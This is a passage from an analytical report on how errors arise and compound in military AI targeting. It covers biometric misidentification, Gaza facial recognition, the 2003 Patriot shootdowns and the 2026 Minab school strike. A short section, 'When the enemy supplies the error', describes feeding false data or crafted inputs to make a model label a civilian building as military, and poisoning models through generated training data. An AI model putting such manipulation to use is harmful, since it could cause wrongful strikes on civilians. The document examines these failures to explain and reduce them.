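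Close attention to a person's body can also prevent a mistake. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing First Platoon*, a review of Annie Jacobsen's book about an American unit in Afghanistan, describes a near miss in 2012. A Palantir program that catalogued sightings picked out a "man in a purple hat" whom US forces had approved for killing, and aircraft were in position to strike. An operator who had watched the real suspect for hundreds of hours looked at the camera feed and saw from the man's face, gait and mannerisms that he was someone else. The operators concluded that the morning light had made his hat look purple. Biometric matching played no part in this error, but a good match might have caught it.

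Biometric evidence can also mislead a review after an attack. In 2013 a court-martial convicted Lieutenant Clint Lorance of murder because his soldiers had shot two Afghan men on his orders. His defense team later presented what it described as biometric proof that at least one of the dead was a Taliban bomber, and President Trump pardoned him. Jacobsen then found that the supposedly dead bomber had reportedly been arrested four times since the shooting. Bill Carney, who had supplied the data, admitted that he had matched a name to old files instead of taking the data from ABIS. Few people could have checked the claim, because the database was classified.

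### What became of the data after August 2021

When the Taliban took Kabul, they captured some of the handheld scanners, known as HIIDE, that American troops had used. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* (March 2022) cites two members of the US military who said that each device could hold several thousand profiles, including which American agency a person worked for, and that the devices were still in use at the time of the takeover. But the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Control and Accountability of DoD Biometric Data Collection Technologies* (2023) reports that they were retired in 2015. Both accounts could be right if retired scanners stayed in the country. The inspector general also found that the HIIDE devices had no encryption, and that Pentagon rules did not require units to certify that they had wiped a scanner before disposing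 of it.

The central US database is probably safe. Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan's highly detailed biometric databases* summarizes an investigation by MIT Technology Review, which found that the scanners gave only limited access because most of the data was on secure remote servers. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed*, a report by the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR), quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying the data was "not at risk of misuse".

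The Afghan government's own systems were a greater worry. The army and police payroll system held home addresses, relatives' names and the details of two people who had vouched for each recruit. One former official told a journalist that the Taliban had access to it. A former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff lost access a week before Kabul fell, and that they believed the Americans had removed the servers. An anonymous volunteer who helped Afghans apply for resettlement gave a third account in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Afghan Data Breach and Resettlement Schemes* (2025), saying that someone took down the main biometric database as Kabul fell and deleted the payroll records remotely about three weeks later. If so, the payroll records were at risk during that time. SIGAR could not establish whether anyone had wiped the former government's biometric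 servers, and had received reports that the Taliban were trying to summon former employees to open them.

Evidence that the Taliban used the data comes mostly from individual accounts. A former commander said that the Taliban held him for 12 days and scanned his fingers and eyes with a HIIDE device, telling him they would kill him if it confirmed that he had been in the military. The device found no match. A judge in hiding said that Taliban members had gone to her mother's house, an address she believed only the Supreme Court's payroll system contained. These people feared a correct match. The American planners had wanted accurate records of who was on their side, but greater accuracy would also make those records more useful to the Taliban.

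### Faces at the checkpoint in Gaza

On November 19, 2023, the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha was walking through an Israeli checkpoint with his family when soldiers told him to step out of the crowd. Frenkel (2024) reported in *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* that cameras had scanned his face and software had flagged him. About half an hour later he heard his name called, and soldiers blindfolded him and led him away. According to Firstpost, he said they beat him and interrogated him for two days before releasing him and calling the arrest a "mistake".

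The error in Abu Toha's case may have been in the list rather than the face match, because in Frenkel's account the system identified him before it flagged him. News summaries treat the case as a facial-recognition failure, but better cameras would not correct a false entry on a list. The software, made by the Israeli company Corsight, also produced false matches. Soldiers said it was less reliable with grainy footage or partly hidden faces, according to a news summary in the AI Incident Database.

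These wrongful detentions are documented, but the public evidence does not show that a face match led to an airstrike. The closest evidence is an officer's statement, in the same summary, that the checkpoint cameras were meant to help build a "hit list" of people who took part in the October 7 attack. *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, by the legal scholar Emelie Andersin for the Lieber Institute, discusses what would follow if face data were fed into Lavender, but does not show that it was. Andersin also notes that facial recognition can at best establish who someone is, not whether they are a civilian or a fighter who has surrendered and is therefore protected by law.

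### Why a wrong match is hard to undo

People cannot replace their irises as they can a stolen bank card. If a system has attached Haji Daro Shar Mohammed's record to another man's irises, that man will trigger the same alert wherever soldiers scan him against that record. A second alert may look like confirmation, although it comes from the same incorrect entry.

The entry also spreads to other agencies and devices. The US military shared the biometrics it collected in Afghanistan with the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, and its scanners stored local copies. An analyst who corrects the central record still has to get the correction into every copy, including those on devices that are offline or in enemy hands. The person concerned may never learn that the record exists. The DoD Inspector General notes that the Privacy Act, the American law on personal data in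 federal files, protects only US citizens and permanent residents, so most Afghans have no right under it to have a record corrected.

A correct match can also lead to a wrong conclusion. A fingerprint on a bomb's battery shows that someone touched the battery, but that person may be the shopkeeper who sold it. Supporters of biometric intelligence, writing for NDU Press (2014), the US National Defense University's publisher, point out that DNA has been used to clear death row inmates as well as to convict people. That is a good argument for keeping samples, but the DNA helped those inmates because they had lawyers and a court that would consider new evidence, which someone on a military watch list usually lacks.

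### Monitoring soldiers

Wearable sensors collect the same sort of data about an army's own troops. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Pentagon tested watches and rings with software meant to detect infections before symptoms appeared. Other projects use sensors to detect heat stroke and exhaustion. These health predictions have no documented role in choosing targets.

The location data is more dangerous. In January 2018 a public map from the fitness company Strava turned out to show soldiers' running routes around bases in Afghanistan and Syria, and that August the Pentagon banned location-tracking devices and apps in operational areas. In July 2023 a gunman killed Stanislav Rzhitsky, a former Russian submarine commander, while Rzhitsky was running in Krasnodar. Rzhitsky had posted his runs on Strava, though there is no public confirmation that the killer used them.

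A watch that tracks sleep could give useful evidence to people reviewing a strike. A record that an analyst had slept three hours in two days would help explain a missed warning. But a commander might also use the record to blame the analyst rather than the shift schedule, so soldiers would have good reason not to wear the watch.

### Reading the brain

A brain-computer interface turns brain signals into commands or data. The clearest link to targeting is a test that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported in 2012. A camera and software scanned a landscape and showed possible threats to a person wearing a cap of electrodes. The cap detected the P300, a signal the brain produces about three-tenths of a second after someone notices something significant. The software alone raised 810 false alarms an hour. With the person included, the system raised five an hour and recognized 91 percent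 of targets.

That large improvement came from a human check on a machine, but the check was a reaction that occurs before the wearer has had time to think about who is in the picture. The operator can still exercise judgment if the signal only marks images for a closer look. But if the signal were used to nominate targets directly, the human in the loop would not yet have decided anything.

DARPA's N3 program, which began in 2018, sought an interface for healthy soldiers that could read from and write to the brain without surgery. Its intended uses included controlling drones. In 2022, one of its research teams reported using magnetic fields to trigger a wing movement in fruit flies in under a second. In 2023, researchers in Sydney, working with the Australian Army, showed soldiers steering a robot dog with a headset that read their commands with up to 94 percent accuracy. At that rate,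 about one command in 17 goes wrong, which is tolerable for steering a robot but not for firing a weapon. No military is publicly known to use such an interface in combat. If one ever sends signals into an operator's brain, investigators may find it hard to tell whether the operator's alarm was their own or induced by the machine.

Courts have been wary of using brain recordings as evidence. In 2008 an Indian court convicted a woman of murder partly because a brain test supposedly showed that she remembered the poisoning, but two years later India's Supreme Court ruled that the authorities could not force such tests on anyone. A headset worn during a strike would at least record brain activity at the time, rather than test memory afterwards. It might show that an operator was drowsy or startled, but not whether the operator believed that a school was a barracks. Soldiers required to wear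 a headset might also object to producing evidence against themselves.

### Drugs, implants and the right to refuse

Armies have given soldiers stimulants since the Second World War. In April 2002 an American F-16 pilot, Harry Schmidt, bombed Canadian troops training near Kandahar, killing four, after mistaking their gunfire for an attack. His lawyers argued that the amphetamine Dexedrine, which the Air Force issued as "go pills", had impaired his judgment. The Air Force rejected that explanation and later reprimanded him for dereliction of duty. Such a dispute is hard to settle afterward because nobody can observe how the same pilot, equally tired, would have acted without the drug. That comparison matters because a pilot who is falling asleep may be more dangerous than one on amphetamines. The pilot still makes the decision, and neither a drug nor fatigue automatically removes responsibility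 for it.

The pills were officially voluntary, but the Air Force's consent form allowed a commander to treat a pilot who refused them as unfit to fly the mission, which gave pilots a strong reason to accept. American law normally requires a soldier's consent to an unapproved drug, though the president can waive this requirement. In 2004 a federal judge stopped compulsory anthrax vaccination because the government had not properly approved the vaccine for that use. After regulators approved it, the Pentagon made the shots compulsory again for many troops. An implant would be a harder case because a soldier can stop taking a pill on leaving the army, but removing an implant may take surgery, and leaving it in may mean depending on the manufacturer for years.

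For implants and most other enhancements, the connection with AI targeting is only a forecast. In *The future of global conflict*, Cantafio Apitz and Marijan (2023) combined 20 reports from Europe and North America and expected cybernetic and genetic enhancement after 2035. Their dates deserve little weight because they also expected constraints to delay military robotics until at least 2035, and Ukraine's drones are already well ahead of that forecast. They think the greatest disruption will come when armies combine technologies, but do not predict which combinations.

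It is also unclear whether the law requires anyone to examine such changes for their effect on civilians. Weapons review under Article 36 covers a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and neither a soldier nor a pill is a weapon. A headset that releases a missile plainly belongs in the review of that missile. A harder case would be a drone unit whose shifts are so long that its crews can work them only on stimulants. Lawyers could call that a method of warfare, but the treaty doesn't settle whether it is one. Doctors would presumably examine the drug, but mainly for harm to the soldier. A stimulant that was safe to take but made operators slightly quicker to see a threat could pass that examination without any weapons lawyer hearing of it.

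## How do errors grow when the systems are linked?

A false fingerprint match or an unfair score does little harm while it stays in the system that produced it. Once another system uses it, people later in the chain often cannot see how unreliable it was. Linked systems that each work well can therefore produce more wrong targets than people expect. The number depends heavily on whether the systems' errors are correlated.

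### Small errors over five steps

Suppose each target goes through five steps. A camera model labels an object, a program matches it with earlier sightings, an analyst identifies the site, a database supplies the coordinates and a planner chooses the aim point. If each step is right 98 percent of the time, the chance that all five are right is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 90 percent. Of 1,000 targets, about 96 would have at least one error.

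This calculation assumes that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at another. Real errors tend to fall on the same hard cases, such as a truck seen through dust. If all five steps went wrong on the same 20 targets in 1,000, only those 20 would carry an error. If no two errors fell on the same target, 100 would, so 96 is close to the worst case. The calculation also ignores corrections, though an analyst may well notice that the camera model has labeled a crane as a launcher, and it counts harmless errors, such as confusing two models of launcher. Clustering reduces the number of targets with errors, but a target with five errors that fit together may look more convincing than a target with one.

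### Checks that read the same record

Suppose about half of the errors matter, so that 50 of the 1,000 targets are wrong. An analyst checks all 1,000 and misses 10 percent of the wrong ones, which leaves five. A lawyer then checks the list and also misses 10 percent. If the lawyer's misses are independent of the analyst's, 0.5 wrong targets get through on average, or one for every 2,000 nominated.

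Now suppose the analyst and the lawyer both rely on a database that still lists a clinic as a barracks. Most of the wrong targets the analyst misses have outdated entries, and the lawyer reads the same entries. If the lawyer misses 80 percent of the five wrong targets that the analyst missed, four get through, instead of the 0.5 expected if their errors were independent. This is a common-cause failure, in which several checks fail together because they depend on the same faulty input, so adding a third person who reads the same entries hardly helps.

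| Number of checks | Wrong targets left if the checks are independent | Wrong targets left if all read the same stale record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.2 |

The 80 percent figure is hypothetical. A military could measure its own by adding targets it knows are wrong to the queue and counting how many of the analyst's misses the lawyer catches. People can also miss the same things without sharing a record, because they had the same training or have both been awake all night. A lawyer who knows where analysts usually make mistakes and checks there can do better than the independent figure.

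Engineers know the problem well from other fields. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) gives the example of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which had 13 backup generators. In 2011 a tsunami more than 40 feet high topped the plant's 30-foot flood walls and knocked out 12 of the generators. The number of generators mattered much less than their location, since most of them stood on low ground.

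### From a score to a list entry

Suppose a camera model estimates a 70 percent chance that a truck carries a launcher. An analyst accepts the label, and the target list shows the truck as a "launcher" without the 70 percent estimate. A second program finds the truck parked outside a warehouse and estimates an 80 percent chance that the warehouse stores missiles, assuming the truck carries a launcher. If the truck is the only reason to suspect the building, the real chance is 0.7 times 0.8, or 56 percent. A planner who sees only the second program's estimate will think the chance is 80 percent, and one who sees only the words "missile warehouse" may assume it is certain.

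The same evidence may then count twice. A program that looks for busy enemy areas could treat the launcher and the warehouse as separate signs of activity on the street, although both depend on one blurry image of a truck.

Someone eventually has to turn probabilities into a yes-or-no decision, and a crew under attack has no time to multiply them. The Patriot air defense system, for example, shows operators its computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to a 2005 MIT Technology Review article. Systems can still keep the probability with each entry for anyone who has time to use it. But the probability helps only if it is roughly right, and the overconfident Air Force program's figures were not.

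### More targets, less time

At an error rate of 5 percent, a list of 50 targets includes two or three wrong ones, and a list of 1,000 includes 50. Better software can lower the rate, but it would have to fall to 0.25 percent for the list of 1,000 to contain as few wrong targets as the list of 50. Viveros Álvarez therefore argues that even a confirmed low margin of error would leave thousands of civilians at risk when a system proposes targets at an unprecedented pace. Defenders can answer that the error rate per strike also matters, since a commander who needs to hit 1,000 real targets should prefer the more accurate method. As with Lavender, that argument holds only if the army would have attacked all 1,000 targets anyway.

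The faster a system operates, the more harm it can do when it fails before a person corrects it. Scharre, who helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, calls this harm the system's "damage potential". Suppose a faulty update makes a targeting program mislabel everything, and staff take an hour to notice. In that hour, one strike would go ahead at a rate of 24 a day, compared with about 42 at a rate of 1,000 a day.

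If both sides use fast systems, nobody fully controls how they interact. On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by nearly 10 percent within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Regulators first blamed one large automated sale, and prosecutors later charged a trader in London with manipulating the market, so the cause remains disputed. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too quickly, but Scharre points out that nobody has the authority to pause a war. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he raised the possibility of a "flash war" that escalates in the same way. No such war has happened, and the analogy is limited because missiles take longer to arrive than trades take to execute, and governments have other reasons to hold back.

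The closest historical warning is the false alarm of September 26, 1983, when a Soviet system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles because its satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and reported a malfunction. That expectation did not come from the satellites, so their error could not affect it. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

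Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, consider this nuclear link much more dangerous than autonomous weapons alone. They define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years, and think autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause one soon because of current costs and production capacity.

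### When the enemy supplies the error

Besides using decoys, an enemy can feed software false data, alter the program, or learn how it behaves and provoke a predictable response. Viveros Álvarez mentions inputs designed to make a model classify a civilian building as a military one. A system can also be corrupted without any enemy involvement. She warns about models trained on data that other models generated, because developers may not know what a model has inherited from the one that produced its data.

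Deception makes error calculations less reliable, because an enemy chooses where the errors fall. A model that labels 98 percent of ordinary images correctly may do far worse on images that someone has prepared to fool it. In a linked system, one planted record can also reach several programs, which then appear to confirm one another. People can catch some false data, since a soldier who receives coordinates for his own base will probably query them. Linking sources that work differently also makes deception harder. A wooden launcher may fool a camera, but the enemy must also fake the radio traffic and heat of a real one to fool other sensors.

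### Three views of why complex systems fail

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known explanation of how small faults combine. In his theory of normal accidents, a system is prone to disaster when its parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw and it is tightly coupled, meaning that a failure passes quickly from part to part with little slack in between. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought they would happen sooner or later, even if rarely, however careful the staff.

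His standard case, which Scharre retells, is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. Then a relief valve stuck open, and its light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes. They had around 2,000 working alarms but could not tell which ones to trust.

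Perrow's theory does not predict when an accident will happen, so a long safe record cannot refute it. A rival school points to organizations that run dangerous, complicated operations with few accidents. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) gives aircraft carrier decks, nuclear submarines and air traffic control as examples, and thinks their staff avoid accidents by staying constantly wary. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with the Patriot system for more than 35 years, did not include Patriot units. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that both schools pay too little attention to how militaries buy software. Contractors often write it with little input from the people who will use it, so the cause of an accident may predate the battle by decades.

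Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that reliability and safety are separate properties, because an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a thesis she supervised, sets out her model, in which safety depends on limits that each level of an organization imposes on the level below and on feedback about whether those limits hold. Accidents happen when nobody enforces a limit, or when the person or program in control has an inaccurate picture of the situation. After a wrong strike, an investigator using this model would ask which limit should have prevented it and why it did not, even if no component had broken.

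The two theories lead to different remedies. Perrow thought that for some systems the only options are to live with catastrophe, shut them down or redesign them radically. For a target list, a redesign might restore slack by holding every nomination overnight. An analyst following Leveson would look for a missing control, such as a rule against striking a site without an image from the past week.

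Scharre applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons. He assumed such a weapon could be lawful and would usually work, and asked what would happen when it didn't. An operator who approves each attack can stop after the first mistake. A fully autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and others of the same type might have the same fault. His argument is about the size of a failure more than its likelihood. The distinction matters because people had approved or set up both of the Patriot shootdowns he used as his military example.

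### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American system that combines a radar to track objects in the air, a computer to classify them and missiles to shoot them down. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, its job was to stop ballistic missiles, though crews could also fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and none caused damage. But according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions in the same skies, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, so the system had millions of chances to mistake a friendly plane for a missile.

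At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq was descending toward Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing both airmen aboard the jet.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes what went wrong. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were based on missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's descent met them. The battery also sent the plane a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) radio challenge and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power, a fault that might not trigger a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a second,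 unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery.

The three safeguards that failed (the computer's classification, the IFF and the human operator) were less independent than Scharre describes. The computer counted a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and the Army had trained the crew to trust the computer, so one silent transponder weakened all three. The second code might not have helped, since a power failure could have disabled both.

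The case also fits Leveson's theory, because most things apart from the Tornado's IFF worked as intended. US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004). McCarthy looked at the levels above the crew. Headquarters could have radioed the battery to narrow its missile criteria, and those who wrote the landing procedures could have kept returning planes away from Patriot batteries, but neither did. According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed if the crew had waited.

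Commanders then ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would check the target again before firing. On April 2, near Karbala, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarizes Central Command's findings, one of two accounts of how the jet was shot down. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command center, which marked it as one. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the center ordered two launches.

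In Hawley's account, the missile on the screen was a phantom caused by radar interference. The officer in charge said, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18. The accounts conflict on whether the operators were looking at the jet and whether anyone meant to fire. In Central Command's version, people mistook repetition for confirmation. Hawley's version is closer to Perrow, because a precaution added after the Tornado's loss combined with the automatic mode in a way the officer had not expected.

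Much else was predictable. The IFF system had performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. In 1992, Hawley had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for fighting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were not a concern. This supports *Machine Failing*'s emphasis on old software decisions.

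Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. Measured against 41,000 flights, the rate is about one in 20,000. A pilot and a missile crew could reasonably care about different figures. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense, and approved each shot itself. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile might have landed before a crew got permission to fire. Hawley writes that, luckily, no more missiles came. The Army later taught crews to question the computer, but similar mistakes were still turning up in tests when he wrote in 2017.

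Such errors can happen without automation. In March 2026, Kuwaiti F/A-18s apparently shot down American F-15s. All six crew members ejected safely. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former pilot said that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian plane.

### When links catch errors

Supporters of linking systems can cite the Tornado case. The British inquiry thought the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognize the plane if they had seen the wider air picture, and the Defense Science Board wanted better connections between air defense systems. A 2026 commentary in Defense Daily, *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, adds that batteries that cannot share radar tracks waste interceptors by firing at the same threat.

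According to Central Command, the links between the batteries near Karbala did the opposite. Suppose two radars each mistake one jet in 100 for a missile. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same jet once in 10,000 times, so their agreement is strong evidence. If the same fault causes both mistakes, both will be wrong once in 100 times, and the second radar increases confidence without improving accuracy. A flight schedule would have been a better second source because radar interference does not cause the errors in it.

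A correction must also arrive in time and stop the attack. In December 2024, after hours of defending against drones and missiles from Yemen, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group saw friendly tracks on a contact others had treated as an incoming missile. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The ship could still fire while the warning spread through command channels. The Navy released its investigation a year later, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to many problems, some systemic.

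A rule that halts an attack until someone resolves any disagreement between sources is practical when the target is a warehouse, which will usually still be there to photograph again the next day. The same rule could be fatal for a crew that may have a minute before a missile hits.

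## What do known strikes show about AI's part in civilian deaths?

The best-documented case of a wrong target passing through an AI platform is the school in Minab, in southern Iran, that American missiles hit on February 28, 2026. Attackers have far more time to assess a building than an incoming missile. The school had been open for years, and analysts had several chances to correct the record that listed it as part of a naval base. Most of the detail comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not released its investigation. For many other strikes, the public does not know whether AI played any part.

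### How a school stayed on the target list

In 2013, satellite images showed the school's building inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), an elite branch of Iran's military. American intelligence classified the building as an IRGC facility, which was probably right at the time. A wall separating it from the base was added between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, reports that the watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Los Angeles Times reports that the building work ended in about 2017 and that an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website.

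In 2019, an analyst studying possible targets in Iran noticed the changes to the building and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the military's official database for developing targets, so the remark never reached commanders. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that analysts reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but none updated the database. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering changes by hand. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

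The New York Times found that targeting officials were using imagery that nobody had updated in seven years. Imagery from 2019, seven years before the strike, cannot fully explain the mistake, because the play markings were visible from space by 2018. Either the image on file predated the markings, or it showed a school and nobody compared it with the database entry.

As the attack approached, planners looked for strikes that would paralyze Iran's forces before they could respond, and the IRGC's navy was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site in Maven with its old classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Preparing a target list now took minutes instead of hours, and the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours.

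Analysts were also trying to update old records before the war, but they started with mobile and more threatening sites and had not reached all the fixed ones. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarizes a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform showed warnings on records that needed rechecking. According to Actualno, a Bulgarian news site that also summarized the report, a senior officer had to approve any such target before it could go on the strike list. Senior commanders approved some of these targets despite the warnings. *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* (Straight Arrow News) reports that two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision directly contributed to the strike on the school.

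Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in the target-development platform but not in Maven. Someone using Maven might then have seen no warning and assumed the record was current. The command's civilian harm team, which cuts had reduced from ten people to one, did not review the site.

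The missiles struck during morning classes, with between 170 and 264 pupils at the school. Just Security reports three hits on the compound, while the Los Angeles Times reports two Tomahawk cruise missiles, which struck the building and its grounds. After the first hit, the principal reportedly moved the children into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. It remains unclear whether anyone checked the result of the first impact before the next missile arrived.

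### Who counted the dead

Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, 168 of them children. The local prosecutor counted 156 deaths, including 120 children, and Amnesty International gives the same figures. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. In an early report carried by Michigan Public (2026), the American broadcaster NPR said at least 165 civilians had died.

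In all four counts, more than 150 people died and most of them were children, but the counts are not independent. At least two came from Iranian authorities, and Amnesty was still asking Iran to admit independent monitors. Some of the variation may come from copying errors, since Military Times gives "at least 168" as the total death toll, while state media used 168 for the children alone.

### The dispute over AI's part

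Within days of the strike, many critics suspected AI. On March 12, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had checked it. The first detailed reply came from former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who told the news site Semafor that people were to blame. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports their argument that Minab was a "deliberate target", chosen in advance from a list that analysts had compiled over decades. The military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving targets. Analysts had overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti thinks AI would be unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information.

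The later discovery of the 2019 remark strongly supports the first part of this argument. People made the error several years before it reached Maven. The claim that AI would have avoided the error is weaker, because the military was not using the software that way. Maven held the site's record and could combine it with satellite imagery, but nothing shows that anyone had set it up to compare the two. Albergotti reports that human reviewers who noticed an anomaly could ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images, but this is little help when nobody notices one.

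The officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry, interviewed by the Los Angeles Times, instead emphasized an accumulation of small failures, including gaps in the information about the site, the compressed schedule, cuts in civilian-protection staff and an overreliance on AI. They probably had better evidence than Semafor's sources did in March, since the inquiry had interviewed people who took part in the strike. But they too spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot compare their account with the full report. In CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), a US official said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, which fits both versions.

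Palantir, which disclaims responsibility for the underlying data, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that people who use tools like Maven often understand them differently from what the contract says. The software could therefore have worked as Palantir promised while some users relied on a check that it did not perform. Just Security suggests that the software may also have "laundered" the old classification into the strike package by making it look like the result of fresh analysis. This is plausible, but nobody has published what the staff saw on their screens.

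None of these accounts describes AI choosing the school by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says that people make the final decisions about what to attack, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not contradict this. It is still disputed whether the people would have decided differently without the software.

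People working without AI might also have missed the error. In 1999, long before Maven, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. At Minab, analysts had seven years to act on the 2019 remark and did not, so a few more hours of preparation might have changed nothing. But a slower process would have given staff more time to open a recent image, and they might have been more inclined to do so if they knew that no software was checking the records. If CNN's account is right, the commanders' choice mattered more than the pace of the work or any reliance on software checks, because the system had flagged some of their information as old. The public evidence supports calling AI a possible contributor to the strike but not its origin.

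The UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September 2026 that the strike was a war crime. It found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it. Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission also criticized the failure to update the targeting intelligence. The officials who described the Pentagon inquiry to the press, however, spoke of an old entry for a building and did not mention a commander. In March, The Washington Post (2026) had reported a third possible explanation from a person familiar with the strike, who said that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list. The person did not know whether the military had confused the depot with the site it struck.

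The first two explanations could both be true. Planners may have expected the commander at the naval base and counted the school as part of the base because of the old database entry. But if a tip about one man prompted the attack, someone had been collecting fresh intelligence on the site, and it would be harder to blame the result on a neglected database. The tip's source would also matter. An informant's mistake would have little to do with AI, whereas software that tracked the wrong phone would raise the same problems as the Israeli tracking tool Where's Daddy.

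### Somalia before and after Maven

Even a complete account of Minab could not show whether AI makes such strikes more or less common, because that requires comparing many strikes with and without AI. The closest attempt so far is a study of Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's computer vision at Baledogle Airbase in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before that date with the two years after, using records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. The Intercept published the same study, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarizes its figures.

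| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The number of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

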